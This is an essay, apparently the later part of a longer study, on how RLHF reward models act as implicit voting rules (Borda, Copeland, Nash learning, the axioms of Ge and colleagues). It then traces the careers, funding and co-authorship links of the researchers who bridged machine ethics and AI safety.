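The choice of method also affects whether evaluators can gain by lying. If two evaluators rate an output 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves a 3, the third can give it a 0 and pull the average down from 5 to 4. The median stays at 6 either way. But the median only removes the incentive to lie when ratings are on a single scale, and every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards dishonesty.

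### Unanimous preferences that a reward model reverses

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) judged RLHF by two axioms, conditions that a good rule ought to meet. Pareto optimality requires that the combined ranking never place one option below another that everybody likes less. All standard voting rules, including the Borda count, meet this condition, but they proved that a reward model can violate it. Pairwise majority consistency requires the rule to choose a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking is possible.

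The problem arises because a real reward model has to score outputs that nobody has compared, so it scores them from their features rather than independently. Ge and colleagues studied the simplest case, a linear model, which scores each output by a weighted sum of a fixed list of numerical features. They assumed that each person's preferences also follow some weighted sum of these features.

Their proof uses three pairs of nearly identical outputs. Most people rank the outputs in an order that favours the first feature, and the rest broadly reverse it. But everyone prefers c′ to c, the other output in its pair, though c′ has slightly less of the first feature and only a tiny bit more of the second. The large differences between the pairs dominate the fit, so the model puts a positive weight on the first feature. Its weight on the second is too small to make up for c′ having less of the first,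 so it ranks c above c′, contrary to everyone's preference.

The result applies to the Bradley-Terry model and many other ways of penalising wrong predictions. Fitting the model to majority decisions restores majority consistency, but no linear rule that uses only majority decisions can satisfy Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues therefore designed a rule that satisfies both. It uses each output's Copeland score, which is the number of other outputs it beats by majority vote. The rule fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the output with the highest score among those that some set of weights could put there without overriding a unanimous preference.

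It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Ranking two nearly identical outputs in the wrong order is harmless if both are good, and many people rarely agree perfectly. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they were not trying to outperform existing RLHF methods. According to Halpern and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy later showed that the failure also occurs in reward models richer than linear ones.

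### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), by Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang, estimates how much benefit people could lose through these failures. Suppose every output gives each person a benefit between 0 and 1. Distortion is the highest average benefit any model could deliver, divided by the average benefit the trained model delivers, in the worst case consistent with the comparisons. A perfect method would have a distortion of 1.

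Distortion depends on η, a measure of how reliably people choose the output that benefits them more. If each person makes one comparison and η is large, no method can guarantee a distortion below about η/2. Without the penalty for drifting from the original model, RLHF's worst-case distortion is between roughly η and a multiple of η squared. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang found that RLHF does exponentially worse when the model has to stay close to the original, and that its distortion has no upper limit if the compared pairs are not independent draws from one distribution.

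Nash learning from human feedback does achieve η/2. Researchers using it look for a language model whose outputs people would prefer at least half the time over those of any rival model, and they do this without a reward model. In the example with 51 and 49 people, this model would always produce A. When majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, it produces each of the three some of the time.

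Nash learning has a better worst case, but it does not always do better. If the 51 people only slightly prefer A to B and the other 49 detest A, B gives more benefit overall. The guarantee assumes that people choose less consistently when they care less, but the 51 always choose A.

Slightly richer data would make some of this disagreement easier to handle. If each person makes one comparison and the answers split evenly, the population may be indifferent or divided into two camps that strongly disagree. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how preferences are distributed. Developers could then choose outputs that suit everyone fairly well over those that delight one camp and anger the other. The change is inexpensive because it requires more answers from each person but not necessarily more people.

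Ariel Procaccia, a computer scientist at Harvard, and his colleagues addressed the problem of paraphrases by weighting each output according to how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other output in the sample. Near-duplicates share the space around them, so adding another hardly affects the scores. Someone still has to choose a measure of closeness, and that measure may rate two sentences as very similar even when they differ by the word "not".

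*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) comes closest to putting the axioms into practice. It describes an algorithm that violated Ge and colleagues' two conditions less often than the Bradley-Terry model did, on both artificial and real preference data. The algorithm is designed only for linear reward models, while the reward models for chatbots are typically neural networks. The researchers leave open whether their approach extends to non-linear models.

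### Whether the brokers carried the idea across

The table compares the authors, references and funding of the three papers that did most to connect RLHF with social choice.

| Paper | Authors with earlier work in either field | Earlier moral-AI papers cited | Funding acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2023 | Hadfield-Menell (AI safety) | None | Open Philanthropy; Schmidt Sciences |
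| Conitzer and colleagues, 2024 | Conitzer and Freedman (machine ethics); Russell (AI safety) | Rossi's group (2016), the Moral Machine voting system (2018), the kidney study (2020) | Open Philanthropy; Russell's centre at Berkeley; two other institutes |
| Ge and colleagues, 2024 | Procaccia (machine ethics) | The Moral Machine voting system | US National Science Foundation; Office of Naval Research |

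The Borda result does not obviously draw on the work of researchers who were active in both fields. Halpern and colleagues trace its central equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who found it before Bradley and Terry, and several others later rediscovered it. Siththaranjan and colleagues cite a 2014 machine learning paper for similar results. They also cite a 2005 paper by Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm on voting rules as statistical estimates, but that was ordinary social choice research from ten years before Conitzer's grant for ethical AI.

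Ge and colleagues' 2024 paper descends from work in machine ethics through Procaccia, whose positions did not make him a broker. He had helped to build the Moral Machine voting system with Ritesh Noothigattu. In 2020 the two of them and Dominik Peters studied which axioms hold when a system learns from pairwise comparisons, and Ge and colleagues say they built on that study. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) gives the same origin. Four of the seven people who wrote the 2024 paper, including Procaccia, also wrote the 2026 survey.

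The position paper is the clearest case of brokerage. It brought Conitzer together with Russell, who had been on panels with him at two of the AAAI workshops, and Freedman was by then at Russell's centre. In his slides *Social Choice for Moral AI*, Conitzer traces the idea from a 2017 paper by his group, which suggested that models of several people's moral values could vote, through the Moral Machine system to later work on "virtual democracy". The position paper cites the Moral Machine system but not the 2017 paper, so its citations don't show where he thinks the idea began.

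Even so, others would probably have made the connection without him. Ge and colleagues, who worked on their paper from September 2023 to May 2024, list nine "independent, concurrent papers" on social choice and RLHF that appeared in that time or shortly before, only one of them Conitzer's. The popularity of chatbots explains so many papers at once better than a suggestion from 2017 does. The brokers' earlier work left a group of people ready to take part, with methods, examples and contacts in AI safety.

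Safety funders also supported some of this work. The Future of Life Institute paid for the Duke project in 2015, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, paid for the Berkeley workshop. Open Philanthropy also gave a fellowship to Cassidy Laidlaw, a co-author of the Borda paper. Ge and colleagues, however, relied on general science funding and a naval grant.

The Duke group meanwhile continued its own research, including a 2021 paper on how people become indecisive when asked about kidney allocation. Conitzer moved to Carnegie Mellon University, and his affiliation in the position paper is the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab there. Research on cooperative AI asks how AI systems with different goals can interact without harmful conflict. This question arises in the position paper's discussion of letting groups that disagree build separate systems. Separate systems would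 spare a minority from living with the majority's choice, but they might conflict with one another.

### What the companies use

According to Conitzer and colleagues, by early 2024 reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was the main method that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google used to make language models more controllable. The people giving feedback came through services such as Upwork, Scale AI and Amazon Mechanical Turk, where the Duke group had found respondents for its kidney survey.

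Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects take a majority vote on each pair of outputs and treat the minority's answers as noise. Fitting a reward model to the results then ranks outputs by how many majority votes they win, which is the Copeland rule rather than the Borda count. In the example with three outputs, this puts A first instead of B. A developer could take this step to clean the data without realising that it changes the voting rule.

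Researchers often collect only one answer per pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does follow majority preferences when a single evaluator labels each pair. But researchers cannot tell from one answer whether other people would have disagreed.

Anthropic has also used constitutional AI, in which people write a list of principles and a language model applies them when it judges outputs. Disagreement about how to judge outputs then becomes disagreement about which principles to list. Anthropic's researchers admitted that they compiled the first list in a "fairly ad-hoc way". Conitzer and colleagues contrast this with a later Anthropic project that drew up principles from public input, and with an OpenAI programme that gave grants for democratic ways to set rules for AI. These two projects are the closest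 the companies in this account came to asking the public which values to use, though asking for input does not commit a company to following it.

Amanda Askell, the philosopher who had argued alongside Geoffrey Irving that AI safety needed social scientists, co-wrote OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models with human feedback. She also co-wrote Anthropic's papers on the helpfulness and harmlessness data and on constitutional AI. Those papers had dozens of authors, so we can't tell from them which ideas were hers. But she was on the teams that built the systems, whereas the social choice researchers mostly analysed them from outside.

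Juries that rank outputs, simulated populations, weights for near-duplicates and the rule that Ge and colleagues designed all remain proposals. Some would cost more. A jury of five, for example, needs five times as many rankings. Others would require a company to state whose preferences it counts and how, which it can avoid doing while the voting rule is implicit in a statistical fit.

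## Why few researchers followed

Rachel Freedman was first author of the kidney exchange study at Duke and later co-wrote the position paper on why chatbot developers should choose their voting rules openly. She counts as a successor, meaning a researcher who began after the first brokers and then published or held posts in both fields. The careers of the brokers' students and junior co-authors should show whether there were few others like her, and may help explain why.

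### Where the junior researchers went

Freedman joined Conitzer's moral AI group in 2016 as an undergraduate. Conitzer's grant from the Future of Life Institute paid for part of the kidney work, according to a poster by Freedman and colleagues. Freedman was already interested in the risks of advanced AI when she joined. She writes in her CV that she co-founded the Oxford Existential Risk Society in 2015–16, while a visiting student at Oxford. After Duke she spent two years writing software for financial institutions, and in 2019 she began a doctorate under Stuart Russell at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI).

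She then worked in both fields at once. CHAI (2020) announced two papers that she was about to present at the same workshop. In one, she and two colleagues analysed what happens when a robot learns from people's choices but is wrong about the options they had. A robot that sees someone take the stairs might infer that the person dislikes lifts, even though the building has none. The other was about how a kidney exchange algorithm should decide on behalf of people who disagree. Since then she has mostly studied reward learning, in which a system learns its objective from human feedback. Her papers with Russell include *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026).

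Caspar Oesterheld came to Conitzer's work from AI safety. When Filan (2023) interviewed him for a podcast, he was Conitzer's doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon and assistant director of the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab. He has written about interactions between AI agents and about decision problems in which someone has predicted the agent's choice in advance. According to a profile by MATS, a training programme for safety researchers (*Caspar Oesterheld*), he has since finished his doctorate and joined Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. He works there on how well AI models reason about questions whose answers nobody can verify. None of this work is about how a machine should weigh moral considerations, so he counts as an AI safety researcher.

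Nathaniel Sauerberg took a similar route. On his web page, he lists a visit to Conitzer's lab, a place in the MATS programme and a summer fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk. The Cooperative AI Foundation pays for his doctorate at the University of Texas.

Andrea Loreggia and Nicholas Mattei helped Rossi develop a measure of the distance between a person's preferences and an ethical ordering, which is machine ethics work. Ritesh Noothigattu, who worked with Ariel Procaccia on the Moral Machine voting system, did not come from a broker's group. All three count as machine ethicists based on the papers they had written by 2020, and any later safety work would change that.

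| Researcher | Link to a broker | Work | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rachel Freedman | Member of Conitzer's group at Duke | Kidney exchange; reward learning | Both |
| Caspar Oesterheld | Conitzer's doctoral student | Cooperation between AI agents; reasoning of AI models | AI safety |
| Nathaniel Sauerberg | Visitor to Conitzer's lab | Algorithmic game theory | AI safety |
| Andrea Loreggia | Co-author of Rossi | Preferences and ethical principles | Machine ethics |
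| Nicholas Mattei | Co-author of Rossi | Preferences and ethical principles | Machine ethics |
| Ritesh Noothigattu | None; co-author of Procaccia | Voting on moral dilemmas | Machine ethics |

One of the six students worked in both fields. Six is too few for a reliable percentage, and people who stayed in research are easier to trace than people who left. A list of students also misses anyone who learned from the brokers by reading their work. For example, Tennant and colleagues built on Wallach's top-down and bottom-up scheme in a 2023 paper about AI safety, and would count as successors if one paper is enough to qualify.

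The researchers who worked in both fields seem to have had few successors, partly because there were so few of them. If Rossi, Wallach and Conitzer had each trained five people, and one in six of those had gone on to work in both fields, there would have been two or three successors in total. Wallach also worked mainly through workshops for people who already had careers. The small number of successors is therefore unsurprising. It is more puzzling that the people around Conitzer mostly ended up in safety while Rossi's co-authors stayed in machine ethics.

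### Seniority and the cost of combining disciplines

One explanation is that working in both fields was less risky for the researchers who did it first. A professor with a permanent post can spend three years on a project that colleagues find odd, but a student who does the same may have trouble getting a job. If this explanation is right, the first researchers to work in both fields should have been well established, and juniors who tried it should have fared badly.

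The brokers were established researchers. Rossi was president of IJCAI when she won her 2015 grant. The Future of Life Institute published her project's slides, which list four research partners at universities including Harvard and MIT. But the list of brokers is based on posts held and grants won, so it was bound to favour senior people.

The prediction about juniors fits the evidence poorly. Freedman's kidney paper won an honourable mention for outstanding student paper at AAAI's 2018 conference, and her 2020 paper on misjudged options won the best paper award at a safety workshop. Paul Christiano was a doctoral student at the start of 2015 and led one of that year's projects, so safety funders were not closed to young researchers. Freedman's success shows that students could work in both fields, but not how many others decided against it. A better test would compare students who tried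 both fields with equally able students who kept to one.

Interdisciplinary research also has its own obstacles. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, found that the more interdisciplinary a proposal to the Australian Research Council was, the less likely it was to be funded. Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2017), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, found that scientists who do interdisciplinary research publish fewer papers, but those papers receive more citations. This tradeoff is worse for students, who need publications before citations have had time to accumulate.

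For a few years, grants gave researchers who worked in both fields some protection from the general penalty. When the Future of Life Institute announced its 2015 grants, Rossi said that the programme's emphasis on safe AI and on many disciplines "fills a gap in the overall scenario of international funding programs". The grants lasted up to three years, and most projects were to start by September 2015. If the general penalty mattered, work across the two fields should have become harder from about 2018, about when safety researchers became scarce at AIES.

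However, the penalty applies to distance between disciplines, and machine ethics and AI safety are not far apart in that sense. Conitzer's project already combined computer science, philosophy and psychology before anyone at a safety organization read it. He would have had the same trouble with an ordinary funder even if AI safety had not existed. So the penalty may help explain why machine ethics stayed small, but it's a poor explanation of why machine ethicists and safety researchers did not mix.

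### What safety funders paid for

If safety funders lost interest in machine ethics after 2015, their later grants should include less of it. The Future of Life Institute's second round can fairly be compared with its 2015 round because the money again came from Elon Musk. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists ten projects, compared with 37 in 2015. Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, described the new round as "more narrowly focused on research in AGI safety and strategy". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI as flexible as human intelligence.

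Only one of the ten projects was clearly machine ethics. Peter Stone of the University of Texas, who had been on the panel about superhuman intelligence at the first AIES, won $200,000 to teach morality to agents that join a team without first agreeing how to work together. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program*, human teammates would give an agent negative feedback whenever it did something they considered morally bad, and over time the agent was supposed to develop an "inner-conscience".

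Machine ethics did not have a large share of the projects in 2015 either. Four of the 37 project leaders that year (Rossi, Conitzer, Weld and Sotala), or 11 percent, clearly worked on it. Including Weller and Steunebrink would raise the share to 16 percent. A round of ten projects with the same priorities would be expected to include one or two on machine ethics, so the fall to one may be due only to the smaller budget. The narrowing that Krakovna described is clearer in other subjects. Legal liability, jobs, financial markets and autonomous weapons all had projects in 2015 and none in 2018.

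The Future of Life Institute's stated aim hardly changed between its 2015 and 2018 calls. It wanted AI whose benefits "are guaranteed" in the first and "have some guarantees" in the second, and both calls added that AI systems "must do what we want them to do". Conitzer had written in 2015 that he hoped advanced AI would act ethically and so be more robust and beneficial, and he could have made the same case in 2018.

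None of the four machine ethicists led a project in the second round, while Stefano Ermon and Owain Evans won grants in both. The list of winners doesn't show whether Rossi or Conitzer applied. Some of the 2018 projects came close to the machine ethicists' subject. Dorsa Sadigh of Stanford planned to collect comparisons from different kinds of people and learn several reward functions from them, instead of one that described nobody well. James Miller, an economist at Smith College, planned to consider whether an AI system could get its values from people who want different things. Safety teams without a machine ethicist could now get money to study disagreement between people.

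Open Philanthropy, which added $1,186,000 to the 2015 round, explained its reasoning in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). It wanted a wide range of approaches because it was too early to know which would matter, but it favoured some, including transparency, robustness in unfamiliar situations, calibrated uncertainty and forecasting. It also thought early work on learning human values might be useful, and gave projects by Russell, Evans and Christiano as examples. It did not mention Rossi or Conitzer. So although machine ethics got money in 2015, even then it was not what interested this funder most.

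In 2018, Open Philanthropy recommended about $159,000 in scholarships for two early-career AI researchers as part of an effort to expand technical AI safety. Two scholarships were too few to change what most students worked on, but they show that safety was the field recruiting. A student interested in both machine ethics and safety had a good reason to emphasise safety when applying.

Machine ethics still received some funding. In her presentation *A vision for the co-evolution of human and artificial moral intelligence*, Schaich Borg, who had worked on the kidney study at Duke, acknowledges funding from OpenAI and the Templeton World Charity Foundation. An established group could get support even from a company building advanced AI. This counts against the simple explanation that machine ethics died for lack of funds, though it is little evidence of whether a new doctoral student could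 have found any.

### Deep learning and AI ethics

Another explanation is a mismatch in technical methods. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, became the main method in AI in the late 2010s, while many machine ethicists wrote rules in formal logic. If this mismatch made it hard to work in both fields, it should have been less of an obstacle for researchers whose methods still applied to trained systems.

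Freedman's career fits this explanation well. The Bradley-Terry model she used at Duke is also the usual basis of reward models for chatbots. The CP-nets that Loreggia and Mattei worked with have no obvious use in training language models, so both would have had to learn more new methods than she did, whatever their interests.

Oesterheld is a counterexample. His work on game theory and decision problems did not start from deep learning either, yet he went into safety without difficulty, as MIRI's mathematicians had before him. Safety researchers were evidently willing to read theory that had little to do with neural networks if it was about the behaviour of very capable agents. Working on the same subject may therefore matter as much as using the same methods.

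The 2015 grants also give a slightly misleading picture of the earlier situation. Open Philanthropy noted that deep learning was "somewhat under-represented" among the projects. It suspected that some strong applicants had withdrawn because the institute had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Rule-based and preference-based projects may therefore have had less competition in 2015 than in an ordinary year. By 2018 even Stone's machine ethics project relied on feedback from people.

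Deep learning also created work for the third community, AI ethics. Systems trained on large amounts of data were soon helping to make decisions about people, and newcomers could study whether those decisions were fair. Many apparently did, since papers on fairness and bias soon outnumbered those on machine ethics in the early AIES programmes. In 2019, a student who cared about morality and computers could find more research to join in AI ethics than in machine ethics.

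None of the six juniors moved to AI ethics. The field must have attracted mainly people who had never met a broker, and who therefore do not appear in a list of the brokers' students. Its attraction is easier to see in the brokers' own careers. Rossi became IBM's global leader for AI ethics, and Conitzer became head of technical AI engagement at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, alongside his post at Carnegie Mellon. Freedman was named a "Rising Star in AI Ethics" in 2021, two years after she had joined a safety centre, so the term "AI ethics" was being used broadly by then.

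The Duke research also found readers outside AI. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* used kidney allocation to test a hybrid method in which AI helps people avoid the ignorance, confusion or bias that often affects their moral judgments. A young researcher who followed this line of research would end up among bioethicists, who have no particular need for AI safety.

Of these explanations, the change in methods best accounts for who moved between the fields, because it distinguishes Freedman from Rossi's co-authors. The growth of AI ethics probably did more to limit how many researchers might have moved. Both explanations may be true, and a handful of careers is too few to show how much each contributed.

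### Do bridging ties last?

The connections the brokers made may also not have lasted. In *Bridge Decay* (2002), Ronald Burt studied bankers in a large organization over four years. About nine in ten of the relationships that bridged separate groups had disappeared a year later. Bankers with more experience of bridging kept theirs longer.

Something similar happened with the workshops. The safety researchers who wrote papers for the first two did not speak at the early AIES conferences. Talking for a day or two gives people little reason to stay in touch afterward.

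Conitzer's ties lasted much longer than the typical banker's. He shared a panel with Russell in 2016 and had worked with Freedman by 2017, and the three co-wrote a position paper in 2024. This agrees with Burt's finding about experience, and also suggests that a joint project holds people together better than a meeting does. The decay of ties explains why a broker has to keep working to hold that position, but it explains less well why so few young researchers formed such ties.

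### Co-authors in safety and ethics, 2020–2025

Roytburg and Miller (2025) covered the years that followed in a much larger study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, including AIES and the main machine learning meetings. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

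Roytburg and Miller classified a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise. They classified each author by applying the same rule to all of that person's papers together. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking those who had written together.

Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1 percent of ties stay within a category. They also traced the shortest paths from one author to another through co-authors, and found that the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. They conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few brokers and is extremely fragile.

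The first figure is solid evidence of a divide, but it leaves out the people most likely to bridge it. It is higher than the separate figures for safety authors (73.5 percent) and ethics authors (68.2 percent), which looks odd for an overall rate. The three figures are consistent if the calculation ignores every tie that involves a mixed author. For every 100 ties between a safety author and an ethics author, there would then be 277 ties within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of the 591 ties, or 83.1 percent, would stay within one category. If these authors had picked partners from among themselves at random, about half of their ties would have stayed within one category.

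Mixed authors make up 51 percent of the people in the network, but an author can count as mixed without being a broker. The ethics keywords include "hate speech" and "transparency", and the safety keywords include "jailbreaking" and "interpretability", so someone who studies how to stop chatbots from producing hate speech could easily count as mixed without having read anything from a second field. Authors with more papers also have more chances to match a keyword from each list. Among all 20,690 authors, most of whom wrote only one of the papers, 18.3 percent are mixed.

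The evidence about a few crucial brokers is weaker. Roytburg and Miller repeated their calculations after randomly shuffling the "safety" and "ethics" labels among authors while keeping every tie in place.

| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths between the fields through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| The same, for the top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Top 1%, after removing the 50 best-connected authors | 13.2% | 14.1% |
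| Top 1%, after removing the 100 best-connected authors | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

With shuffled labels, the top 1 percent of authors still lie on 52.9 percent of the paths. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few people write with many others, as in most of science. The same concentration would appear between any two groups in this network. The real labels add five points, a statistically significant but small difference. Removing the best-connected authors has almost the same effect with real and shuffled labels, so the fragility isn't specific to safety and ethics. The 2025 abstract included the claim that collaboration between the fields depends on "a handful of critical brokers", but the 2026 abstract does not.

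The last row of the table shows a barrier, since fewer pairs are connected than chance would produce. But only 15.0 percent of pairs within ethics are connected in five steps, a lower share than for pairs that cross the two fields. Ethics researchers seem to be poorly connected to each other as well as to safety researchers.

The study cannot show what happened to the brokers' successors, because it covers AI ethics broadly. "Machine ethics" is just one of its 102 keywords, next to terms such as "facial recognition" and "copyright". The data also begin in 2020 and leave out journals and preprints, and Roytburg and Miller point out that co-authorship misses people who influence each other without writing together. The study does show that safety and its nearest neighbouring field were still divided after the first brokers, when both had thousands of researchers, so a lack of people can't be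 the whole reason that two fields stay apart.

### Institutions in place of individuals

Organizations could do some of what the brokers did and would outlast any one career. The clearest attempt is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which has both subjects in its name. The paper by Roytburg and Miller appeared in July 2026 in the second volume of IASEAI's conference proceedings, which AAAI hosts. The paper starts on page 650, so the conference attracts a fair amount of research.

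Researchers in the two fields can attend the same conference without working together. Roytburg and Miller welcome the association but observe that its calls for papers still tend to put safety and ethics in separate tracks, much as the organizers at Phoenix put them in separate sessions ten years earlier. They recommend joint tracks, review panels drawn from both sides, and meetings for doctoral students that would require technical and social scientists to write together. Such meetings would reach researchers before they settled into one field, and the brokers' workshops had offered nothing like them.

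Bristow and colleagues suggest "holistic institutions", in which different teams or departments handle different concerns. This could calm arguments about priorities, since nobody would have to give up their own subject. But researchers in each department could still know as little about the other's work as they had when the fields were separate, unless someone in the institution had the job of knowing both.

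Conitzer's lab at Carnegie Mellon is the closest any of the brokers came to running an institution. In the Future of Life Institute's *Vincent Conitzer*, he cites the lab as an example of his research on AI existential safety and describes its goal as new foundations for game theory. The lab gave Oesterheld a post and hosted Sauerberg as a visitor, which is more than any of the workshops did for a junior researcher. But it studies how AI agents can cooperate, and a student could do that well without taking up the moral questions Conitzer had worked on at Duke.
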